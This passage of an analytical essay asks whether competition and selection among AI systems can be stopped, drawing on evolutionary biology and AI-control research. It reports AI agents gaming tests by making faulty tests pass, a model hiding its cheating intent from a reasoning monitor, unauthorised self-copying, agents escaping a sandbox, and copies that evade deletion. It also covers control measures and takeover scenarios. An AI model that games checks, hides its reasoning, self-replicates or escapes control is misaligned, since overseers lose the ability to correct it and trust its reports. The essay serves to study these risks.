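If there are instead a thousand separate wholes with the same risk, about ten fail in each period. As long as the survivors' offspring fill the gaps, the population can go on indefinitely. Even two wholes are much safer than one. If their failures are independent and the survivor always replaces the other in time, both fail in the same period only once in 10,000 periods on average, so the pair has a 99 per cent chance of lasting 100 periods.

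Having several rivals offers less protection against disasters that hit all of them at once, such as a nuclear war or an AI that copies itself across borders. If each period brings a 0.1 per cent chance of such a disaster, even a thousand rivals have only a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100 periods. Rivalry could also cause the disaster, for example through an arms race. A single world order might therefore be safer than many competing states, but only if it removed more risk than it added by leaving nothing to replace it if it failed.

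### The argument over Gaia

Biologists have argued for more than forty years about one whole that has no rivals, the Earth together with its life. In the 1970s James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that life regulates the Earth's atmosphere and temperature in ways that keep the planet habitable. The planet has stayed habitable for about 4 billion years. Natural selection explains this kind of regulation in a body, because bodies that regulated themselves badly left fewer offspring.

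The biologist W. Ford Doolittle attacked the Gaia hypothesis in 1981. In *Darwinizing Gaia* (2022), he recalls that Lovelock's book delighted and infuriated him, and that he thought it "deeply wrongheaded about evolution by natural selection". Richard Dawkins raised a similar objection the next year in *The Extended Phenotype*. In *Gaia*, Meynell and Lopez sum up the criticism by saying that the Earth does not reproduce and does not belong to a population of Earths. According to *Is the Earth an organism?*, selection could have produced the Earth's regulation only if there were many dead planets whose regulation had failed and a few living ones such as ours.

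The critics accepted that living things help to keep the Earth habitable, but held that this is a lucky side effect. An earthworm burrows for its own benefit, and its burrows happen to let air into the soil. Selection among earthworms would preserve the burrowing whether it helped the rest of life or harmed it.

Doolittle later changed his mind and now argues that things can undergo selection without reproducing, if some last longer than others because of how they differ. Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets, half with a 1 per cent chance of losing all life in each period and half with a 5 per cent chance. After 100 periods, about 183 of the sturdier planets and 3 of the more fragile ones still have life. The sturdier planets have gone from 50 to 98 per cent of all inhabited planets, although no planet has reproduced.

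This kind of selection is weak. Only 186 of the 1,000 planets are left, and nothing has produced a planet sturdier than those at the start. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* points out that without copying and mutation, selection may only be able to sort existing variation, which can only shrink. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* adds that differential survival does not explain why a biosphere would tend to acquire features that help it last.

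Hermida and Okasha accept that selection by survival alone can work in a population, but not that it can work on a single entity. They compare the Earth's survival to one toss of a slightly biased coin. If the coin lands heads, nobody can tell whether the bias or chance was responsible. In the example of the planets, a single planet that is equally likely to be of either kind has about a 19 per cent chance of surviving 100 periods. If it survives, it is probably of the sturdier kind, but selection did not make it so. By the same reasoning, a world government that had lasted for thousands of years would probably be robust, but knowing this is little help to people deciding whether to found one.

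In a later essay also called *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) answers that life on Earth did once have rivals. The last common ancestor of everything now alive was already a fairly complex cell, so it must have had competitors, and all their descendants have died out. Its own descendants may have outlasted theirs because they could eat one another and exchange genes. Hermida and Okasha reply that any such rivals must have died out very early, before most of the features that the Gaia hypothesis tries to explain arose.

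A lone system can also improve by trial and error, if its errors are not fatal. Tim Lenton and colleagues propose that when life damages its environment badly, it may come close to extinction and then settle into a different arrangement. Unstable arrangements break down sooner, so the planet spends most of its time in stable ones. Hermida and Okasha think this makes sense but doubt it counts as natural selection. Each new arrangement may also be no better than the last, and every breakdown risks ending life altogether.

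### Bostrom's singleton

The objection to Gaia does not apply to institutions that people design, because people can plan and evolution cannot. Hermida and Okasha explain the difference between selection and other kinds of improvement with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. All the children in a class may be good at music because each had lessons, or because the school admitted only children who passed a music exam. The exam works like natural selection and requires many candidates, but lessons can improve a single child. Lawmakers who rewrite a constitution after a narrow escape are more like the music teacher, so they do not need many other worlds to have failed first.

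Bostrom's paper argues for using foresight in this way. He imagined a future in which people can copy their minds into computers, and worried that competition would favour copies that worked without rest or that replaced parts of themselves until nobody conscious was left. He asked what people could do if competition led to this, without claiming that it would.

One option was to stop such minds from arising. Error-correcting codes might prevent random copying mistakes, but learning and new combinations of skills would still change the minds. Preventing those changes too might require a completely static society, which Bostrom considered undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, since some people alive today would gladly give up leisure and make many copies of themselves.

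Bostrom preferred to change what competition rewards. A government could tax the practices that threaten worthwhile lives, subsidise the lives themselves, and ban only the most dangerous kinds of agent. Competition would continue, but under rules that let the types of agent people value compete successfully. He thought only a "singleton", a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level, could do this for long. A singleton would have no outside competitors, so it could put people's welfare ahead of productivity without being outcompeted.

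A singleton could take very different forms. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an overwhelmingly powerful machine and a stable alliance of leading powers. His *What is a Singleton?* also describes a moral code that enforces itself because its followers favor one another. He argued that a singleton could permit novelty and experiment, since it could step in later if some development threatened its constitution. Firms, cities and methods could therefore still differ and compete, which answers part of the accelerationists' argument about variance.

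Foresight also has limits, however. People who design a national constitution can study many failed governments, but there are no failed world orders to learn from. Designers of a world order would have to extrapolate from smaller institutions to a larger one that had to cope with a new technology. According to Scientific American's essay, computer scientists do not know how AI will develop over even the next ten years, and people would need to act with more coherence and foresight than they have shown over climate change.

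### Decay and capture

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an accelerationist text, argues against the idea of design on the grounds that top-down control fails if the people at the top are corrupt or if information is lost on its way up to them. If each of five layers of officials passes on 95 per cent of what matters, the people at the top receive about 77 per cent of it. Better information will not help if those people are corrupt.

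The same faults affect firms and states, which also have hierarchies. A corrupt firm may lose its customers, and a corrupt state may lose a war or its most capable citizens. Competition corrects some of these failures by replacing the organisations responsible, though often slowly and with great harm to people. A singleton, the one arrangement without competitors, would lack this correction, so the accelerationists' objection is strongest against it.

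Much depends on whether the risk of failure rises or falls as the institution ages. The table below compares three world orders that all start with a 1 per cent risk of failure per period.

| Change in the risk of failure | Chance of lasting 100 periods | Chance of lasting 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 5% each period | 82% | 82% |
| Stays the same | 37% | 0.004% |
| Rises by 2% each period | 4% | 0% |

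The percentages in the left-hand column are relative, so in the first row the risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent and so on. A lone institution can have a good chance of lasting indefinitely if people keep learning from mistakes that they survive, but it is very likely to fail if officials gradually weaken its safeguards. Nobody knows which row would describe an actual world order, and the history of states can't show us, because states have always had rivals to fear and to copy.

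Designers could reduce the danger of capture by dividing power so that no single group could take over. An alliance or a shared moral code has no one at the top to corrupt, and genomes suppress drivers without any central authority. But the members of an alliance can still compete, and one may break the agreement once it expects to win. Tighter central control makes this harder but gives more power to anyone who captures the centre. Bostrom wrote that a stable alliance would need to have no external competitors and to prevent internal challenges to its constitution.

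Lasting capture of a singleton might also be worse than its collapse. After a collapse, states may begin competing again and perhaps try something better. But if a small group or a badly designed AI captures the singleton and keeps it stable, there may be nobody left with the power to replace it. The likelihood that a world order will last is therefore weak evidence about whether people should want it to.

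### What remains of the futility claim

World politics is still far from a singleton. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. The two countries did agree to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Trump said that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke notes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the US Treasury Secretary's account of a further understanding on military decisions.

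The two versions of the futility claim fare differently at each level.

| Who restrains whom | "Nobody can do it" | "Whoever does it will lose" |
|---|---|---|
| A firm restrains its agents | Weak, as long as the firm controls which agents it copies and deletes | Holds for restraint that costs the firm more than it saves, unless its rivals face the same rule |
| A state restrains its firms | Weak, since governments already restrict access to some models | Holds for restraint or spending on people that slows the state down, unless its rivals accept the same limits |
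| A world order restrains states | Open, since nobody has built one and biology has no example | Does not apply, because there is no rival to lose to |

The claim about losing is therefore most convincing for states. No existing authority can override the pressure on governments the way a government can override the pressure on its firms. Even for states, the claim covers only restraint that weakens them, and the loss could take a long time to come if growth is slow or rivals cannot conquer one another.

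A treaty could relieve the pressure on states without a full world government, as long as it bound every state able to build competitive AI and each could check on the others. If one capable state stayed outside, the members would still have a rival, and the claim about losing would apply to all of them.

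## Whether selection among AIs can be switched off by design

Even a treaty that bound every capable state would need a practical way to stop selection among AIs. Removing any one of variation, heredity or differences in reproduction would stop it, but no genome, body or colony keeps any of the three at zero for long. Engineers have an advantage over biology because computers can copy a file without error.

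### Exact copying

The technologist Perry Metzger compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to "trying to get rid of gravitation", arguing that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, replied that the amount of pressure matters. By the Price equation, little change builds up if a trait hardly varies or if offspring hardly resemble their parents. Companies compete and go bankrupt, for example, but a spin-off resembles its parent company so loosely that the effects of selection fade within a few generations.

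Yudkowsky also considered microscopic machines that build copies of themselves. The Foresight Institute, which works on nanotechnology, had suggested encrypting the machines' building instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble the whole file. Each new machine would get the original encrypted file, so a mistake in building one machine would not alter the instructions it passed on.

Some errors could still spread without changing the file. A robot arm that leaves out one atom might build other arms that leave out the same atom. Yudkowsky called such errors prions, after the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. If one of them cut a machine's copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, the faulty machines would take about 3,000 years to double in number relative to the others. But within two days, a population that doubles every 1,000 seconds would need more atoms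 than the Earth contains, so selection would have no time to work.

A reader of the essay pointed out that if an error disables the circuit that makes a machine stop copying itself, a single step of selection is enough for disaster. Exact copying is therefore a better defence against the slow build-up of complex adaptations than against one very harmful change.

An AI model is also a file, much larger than a genome. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, cite an error rate of at most one in ten billion letters for DNA copying after proofreading and repair. At that rate, a copy of a model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each would contain about 1,600 errors. Computers can detect such errors by comparing a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, before and after copying. If the hash has 256 bits, a randomly damaged copy has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of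 passing the check. When a copy fails, the computer makes another.

Boudry and Friederich classify most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because, although some viruses spread faster than others, the viruses' copies do not mutate.

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) extends the same idea, arguing that advanced AI could preserve a goal, such as a ban on certain weapons, for millions or even billions of years with almost no risk of copying errors. Storing copies of the goal at several sites adds protection. Suppose each of ten sites has a one in a thousand chance of losing its copy in a given year, and the surviving sites replace any lost copies at the end of the year. If the losses are independent, all ten sites fail in the same year only once in 10³⁰ years on average, but a war or a deliberate attack could destroy all ten at once.

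A developer can check every running copy of a model against the original and replace any that differ. Animals have no method as reliable, because the body has no master copy to compare its cells with. Mutations build up again even after a single-cell bottleneck. But any flaw in the original model is also in every copy.

### Changes that exact copying does not prevent

Two AI systems can run identical model files and still behave differently, because users give them different prompts and agents may keep notes or write tools for later use. Developers also change the models themselves by training them further (fine-tuning) or by merging several into one. Later systems can inherit any of these changes. Like Yudkowsky's prions, many of them are outside the protected file, but they can have much larger effects than a missing atom.

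Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, give the example of Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. The system can also update the underlying model along with them. AIs might also borrow from unrelated systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model could work out what functions it needs to survive and find ready-made code for them, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other lineages.

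Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare how quickly populations adapt with and without such changes. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and in each generation only one of the actions allows them to reproduce. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest when a share p of its members choose it. A lineage that always chose the same action would eventually die out. If a share f choose the first action, the lineage loses growth of

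p × log(p/f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

per generation compared with the best possible lineage.

Under Darwinian evolution in this model, each individual's behaviour is fixed, so the population adapts only as the better-suited types spread. This can take arbitrarily long if those types are rare at first. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned. Under agent-directed evolution, individuals make several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is fastest and Darwinian evolution is slowest.

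A developer could therefore stop all selection among agents, and the agents could still change quickly by redesigning themselves. Lo and Zhao also show that a lineage can grow more slowly if its agents' test rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose the first action succeeds 90 per cent of the time but the test rewards agents for choosing it half the time. Agents that do so get a perfect score, and they reach it sooner if they test more variants, but their lineage grows about 31 per cent less per generation than it could.

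As a remedy, a firm could imitate the animal germline by letting agents learn during a job but starting each new job from the master file, which would change only with human approval. Unapproved changes would disappear with the agent, as a mutation in a liver cell disappears with the body.

This barrier would be easy to build, but a firm that isolated its agents in this way would lose much of their value, whereas a body loses little by keeping its liver's mutations out of its eggs. Agents are often useful precisely because they pass on what they learn. Lo and Zhao give the example of roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents that worked together in 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents explored different approaches, shared intermediate results and built on the promising ones. According to OpenAI, they reached a proposed solution in about 88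 hours and spent another 17 formalising and verifying it by computer.

### Domesticated AI

Developers may not have to remove variation or heredity if they control reproduction. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people decide which of its members reproduce. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that today's AIs are domesticated, since people decide which models to develop, release and retire.

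Boudry and Friederich criticise Hendrycks's argument that selection will make AIs selfish. Hendrycks relies on the Darwinian conditions for selection, which breeding also satisfies. Yet many dog breeds are meek and obedient, because people prevented aggressive dogs from breeding. They think Hendrycks shows that selection in a broad sense, which includes breeding, will act on AIs, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

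Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between firms does not change this, because customers and regulators can reward safety. Flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They admit that AI has many more uses than an aeroplane and that engineers understand it less well. They also stress that domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for how well they kill.

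Domestication directs selection without ending it. Selection among dogs continues as long as breeders prefer some to others. A developer can go further by keeping only one version of a model and copying it exactly. If the copies cannot change themselves in lasting ways, selection among them stops until the developer chooses the next version. Growing a body from a single cell has a similar effect on selection among that body's cells, but a developer can test the chosen version first and withdraw it later.

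This works only for copies the developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and then modify it and pass it on. The developer cannot recall those copies.

### Escape from imperfect control

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about AI that can evolve. Szathmáry co-founded the theory of major transitions. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. Selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, a simulated world where small programs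 copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and where parasites evolved without anyone selecting for them.

Müller and his colleagues argue that breeding an AI differs from breeding a cow because developers select AIs for intelligence, which may help them deceive people and escape. Farmers selected animals for traits such as milk and fur, which did not make the animals harder to control. But an AI would not need superhuman intelligence to be dangerous. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without having a brain.

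According to the same announcement from Szathmáry's institute, any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for ways of escaping it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI are running, and one in a thousand is good at hiding. Each attempt to remove them deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of those good at hiding, and the survivors multiply tenfold before the next attempt.

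| | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| After the first attempt | 9,990 | 500 | 4.8% |
| After the second | 999 | 2,500 | 71% |
| After the third | 100 | 12,500 | 99% |

The announcement concludes that people must keep central control of AI reproduction, and that this control must be "absolute and complete".

Imperfect control fails in this example because some copies differ from the rest, so exact copying would make it far more effective, and perhaps sufficient. Without the evasive type, the same attempts would reduce the million copies to about one after the fifth, even though each attempt misses 1 per cent of them. But copies that can rewrite their own code do not have to wait for a lucky mutation, and unlike bacteria exposed to a drug, they could study the method being used against them.

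### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Boudry replied to Müller and his colleagues in a Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and in a fuller essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He agrees that blind evolution among AIs would be dangerous but disputes that it is near. Much of the disagreement concerns the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that Zhang and colleagues described in 2025.

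The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Successful versions join the archive and can be modified in turn. Since the agents are themselves code, an agent that programs better may also be better at improving itself.

Müller and his colleagues see systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine as moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that people chose the tests. They are SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix faults in software, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. An agent's scores largely determine whether it produces offspring, and no agent copies itself outside the experiment. Boudry has the better case on who controls reproduction. If the researchers removed the tests, the Darwin Gödel Machine would have little basis for choosing parents, whereas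 the programs in Tierra compete without any test.

But the system shows that people can hand over most of the work of producing variation while keeping control of selection. Their control depends heavily on how good the tests are, and Lo and Zhao's result about wrong targets applies directly.

Boudry also rejects the argument that open-weight models already resemble an ecosystem because so many people copy and modify them. He compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of breeders independently produced many different crops. He argues that someone who selects an AI for addictiveness or for use in attacks is still a breeder, though one with bad aims. This fairly answers the claim that selection has become blind, but it does less to show that selection can be ended, because thousands of independent breeders are much harder to stop than one laboratory.

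If AIs did go feral, reproducing without human supervision, Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and thinks that well-behaved AIs could hunt the feral ones. He also denies that greater intelligence brings a desire to escape, since chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can't access anything on its computer outside the game, while many AI agents can.

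### What tests can miss

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even AI breeding under human control can go wrong. Developers can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a failure occurs once in a million uses, for instance, 10,000 tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. Müller and colleagues also argue that deception gives an AI leverage over people, whether the deception came from evolution or training. Models have already copied themselves without authorisation in tests. The researchers do not attribute this to evolution, but they think it could open the way to an ecosystem scenario. Given what is at stake, they want regulation before the danger is certain.

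Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged animals by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because he and Friederich had noted that crops bred this way sometimes turned poisonous. A poisonous potato also harms fewer people than a faulty model with millions of copies. Boudry adds that excessive precaution also causes harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented.

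Boudry argues that a language model gains nothing by deceiving a user, because this does not affect how many copies of the model people make later. A moth whose wings mimic another species, by contrast, leaves more offspring. His argument is strongest for a model that people have finished developing. While they are still choosing between versions, they may keep one that only appears honest in tests, whether or not it has goals.

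A reader of the essay objected that OpenAI agents had recently broken out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a serious loss of control over what the agents did. But by Boudry and Friederich's definition, AIs go feral only when people also lose control over which of them reproduce.

Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides therefore agree on the most important rule and disagree mainly about how urgent it is.

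### From a warning to a standard

Rana and Singh think the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to enforce unless regulators can measure it. They propose checking an AI system, including its tools and surroundings, for the following properties.

| Property | What an assessor would look for |
|---|---|
| Replication | The system can start new copies of itself |
| Heredity | Prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions |
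| Variation | The system rewrites, retrains or merges its parts |
| Selection | Rewards, test scores, popularity or evasion affect what persists |
| Access | The system can reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or similar resources |

Developers of powerful agents would record the descent of prompts and memories as well as models. They would run agents in closed environments, use signed versions that they could revoke, and test whether shutdown still worked in unfamiliar conditions. Agents could not obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Rana and Singh want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable it is.

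The Darwin Gödel Machine has at least the heredity, variation and selection on this list, although Boudry considers it domesticated. The list counts both human-made tests and survival in the wild as selection pressures, so we can use it to tell whether a system could evolve, but not whether people still control it.

Most of the proposed thresholds are also prohibitions rather than quantities. A useful measure would be the average number of unauthorised copies each existing copy leaves before people delete it. A lineage dies out if this number stays below one. In the earlier example, it was 0.1 for ordinary copies and 5 for evasive ones.

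Computers could refuse to run any version of an AI without a valid signature, much as most animal cells can't divide without growth signals. A signature is much harder to forge by chance than a chemical signal, but an AI might steal the key or find a computer that doesn't check. Cancer cells acquire the ability to get around growth controls only through mutation and selection.

### Policing among AI agents

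Honeybee workers suppress one another's reproduction without central control. AI agents might likewise keep one another honest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when agents see a teammate cheat, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to change the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents cheated by making their code pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, they could also read a record of their teammates' code, with each submission usually labelled as accepted or rejected.

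| What the agents saw, in several experiments | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, because they worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

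Agents also began cheating without an example to copy. When team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading the same statement, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not shown the statement.

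The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the reviewed cheats went on to cheat. Honeybee policing catches cheats about as reliably, but hardly any workers try to cheat while the colony has a queen.

Several differences could explain why rejection deterred the agents so much less. A rejected cheat stayed in the record as a working example that other agents could copy, whereas an egg is gone once a bee eats it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would help. A honeybee worker that lays no eggs still gains from raising the queen's sons, but in most of Vaid's experiments honesty had no visible reward, because honest code failed the faulty test and was also rejected. Selection has also favoured restraint in bees over many generations, while the models these agents ran on did not change.

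In the experiments, a way of cheating spread among agents, and agents adapted it in their own code. Nobody made extra copies of the agents that cheated successfully, so the experiments did not test selection among the agents themselves. Stopping selection among models might therefore not stop competition among the habits and methods that agents learn from one another.

Early warnings worked better than later penalties. In one experiment, an honest agent warned the team in chat, naming the faulty test and repeating the rule. After this warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the record showed as accepted. In another experiment, with no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheat and no warning. This fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

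Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest code. On the first problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends strongly on the task.

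Starting a new agent removed most of the effect of having seen an accepted cheat. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. This supports regularly restarting agents from a clean file, although longer notes or a shared code library might preserve more of the effect.

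The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Honest agents may also be unable to stop others from cheating. In an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, which Vaid also cites, agents reported a cheat to the rest of their group but had no tools to stop it from spreading.

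Punishment during training can make cheating harder to find. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained the model hard against it, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention there. Anarchistic honeybee workers escape policing in a similar way, because their eggs seem to pass as the queen's.

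## Who would belong to the new whole, and whether natural means good

Honeybee workers destroy eggs laid by other workers in their colony, but they also steal honey from weaker colonies. A major transition suppresses competition among the members of the new whole but doesn't protect anyone outside it. If AIs went through such a transition, people would be either members of the new whole or outsiders.

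### Wholes made of copies

Copies of a single AI model look like the easiest AIs to join into a whole, because they start out as alike as the cells of a young body. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) explored where this might lead for emulations, computer models of human brains that could do those people's work. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He made a similar argument about intelligent software in general in a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

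Firms would profit from emulations willing to sacrifice themselves. A firm could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold, since no copy would work long enough to get tired or bored. An emulation that cared about its own survival would prefer to escape, but a member of a superorganism would accept deletion.

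In an unregulated market, self-concerned emulations might not survive competition. Suppose they earn $1.00 from an hour of computing and members of a superorganism earn $1.10. The superorganism keeps adding copies until an hour costs $1.10 to rent, and the others can no longer afford to run. Competition between groups of emulations would then favour those with the least internal conflict.

Regularly deleting copies and starting new ones from the saved state would also work like a single-cell bottleneck. Copies that run for a long time have different experiences and their motives may diverge, but fresh copies all start with the same motives.

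Being identical does not by itself make copies loyal to one another. Cells sacrifice themselves for their clones because selection has shaped them to do so over many generations. A copied mind that cared mainly about its own survival would see every other copy as a rival. Shulman therefore looks for other sources of loyalty. A soldier may be willing to die for her country, and more willing if a copy can continue her life. In a survey of philosophers, over a third leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Even a mind that cared only about its own future copies would want them to care about one another.

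This loyalty need not extend to outsiders. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other completely by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. If the attackers are individuals who want to live, each faces a 90 per cent chance of death, whereas a superorganism loses only copies it can replace. It would need a little over three doublings to recover, and Shulman cites economic models in which an economy of emulations might double every few weeks.

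Shulman also thinks such loyalty could help enforce treaties. If two states that distrust each other were each run by copies of a different emulation, they could send out joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and each state could regularly restore its inspectors to an earlier saved version so that they would not carry military secrets home. States might then be able to check on one another without exposing themselves to attack. But Shulman warns that a government could also use loyal copies to staff a permanent tyranny, with a copy watching each resident.

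### A transition that leaves people behind

Szathmáry and his colleagues consider a new major transition a threat partly because AIs and people need the same resources. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AIs that copied themselves efficiently would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. For example, a population of AIs that used 1 per cent of the world's electricity and doubled every year would need all of it within seven years. Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could "replace or at least dominate humans".

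In this scenario, people do not become parts of anything. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry first defined major transitions mainly as changes in how life stores and transmits information. Biologists later put more emphasis on individuals joining into larger ones. The abstract of the researchers' warning, reprinted by The Living Library, suggests that evolvable AI could change both the units of evolution and the material they are made of, creating a possible "Life 2.0". Such a change can leave the old material with a lesser role, as happened to RNA when DNA took over storing genes.

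Ending selection among AIs would remove only part of this threat. AIs that had stopped competing with one another could still compete with people for electricity and land, and might do so more effectively together.

Boudry, writing in Quillette, thinks uncontrolled evolution among AIs is further off than the warning suggests. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, writing in Open Forum, doubts that current trends amount to a major transition. AI systems are becoming larger and more complex, new training methods reorganise how they process information, and teams of agents blur what counts as a single AI. Brooks agrees that past transitions had similar features, but points out that ordinary evolution has them too, on a smaller scale. He would call it a major transition if an entirely new realm of intelligent life appeared, or if people and machines formed a lasting partnership and evolved together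 into a new kind of individual.

### People and AIs as one unit

The biologist Paul Rainey, one of the researchers who used cheating bacteria as the offspring of their mats, has worked out what such a partnership would require. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, he first asks whether people could join together as bees do in a hive. A government would have to assign everyone to a group, forbid people to leave it or have children outside it, and replace unsuccessful groups with offshoots of successful ones. Rainey thinks individuals would gain so much by breaking these rules that the groups could not last without outside enforcement. They might last if each had a single breeding line, like a queen bee's, and everyone else worked for it. He considers this extremely unlikely and "truly horrific" from the standpoint of people today.

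A partnership with AI would need much less. Suppose the law required everyone to have an AI device that learned from its user, and required parents to copy the contents of their devices onto their children's devices. Pairs of person and device would then meet all three Darwinian conditions: the pairs would differ from one another, children's pairs would resemble their parents', and some pairs would have more children than others. This would be true even though the device was never part of an egg or sperm.

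Rainey calls this outside support scaffolding, because it makes a group reproduce as a unit before it can do so by itself. His laboratory tested the idea with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers put mixtures of the two into 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded the 30 mixtures furthest from an equal split and started two new wells from each of the rest. After 35 rounds, these communities still contained both strains. When they chose wells at random instead, the green strain, which grew faster, took over every well.

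Selection from outside can therefore hold unrelated partners together. Rainey expects such partners to evolve ways of keeping the balance themselves, so that they no longer need the scaffold. Mathematical models support this, but the experiment did not test it.

He calls transitions between people and AI devices "imminently realizable". A government might be able to impose the inheritance rule soon, but selection among the pairs would be slow, because new pairs form only when people have children. At 30 years a generation, a type of pair with a 10 per cent advantage would take more than 1,400 years to rise from 1 per cent of the population to half. The AI would probably have changed beyond recognition by then. Habit could make people dependent on their devices much sooner, with little contribution from selection among the pairs.

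The device and its user would also have different interests if the AI could spread other than through the user's children. A microbe that can infect new hosts may gain by harming its present one. Similarly, companies can sell an AI model to new customers whether or not its current users have children. Rainey worries that governments or religious groups might try to steer children's behaviour by tampering with what they inherit.

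Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, imagine a much larger partner, an AI system embedded in institutions around the world that has no offspring but learns from people and shapes what they do. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people in such a partnership could provide energy and reproduction while the AI served as the information hub. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of such a partnership in AI's influence on people's choice of romantic partners, careers and access to education.

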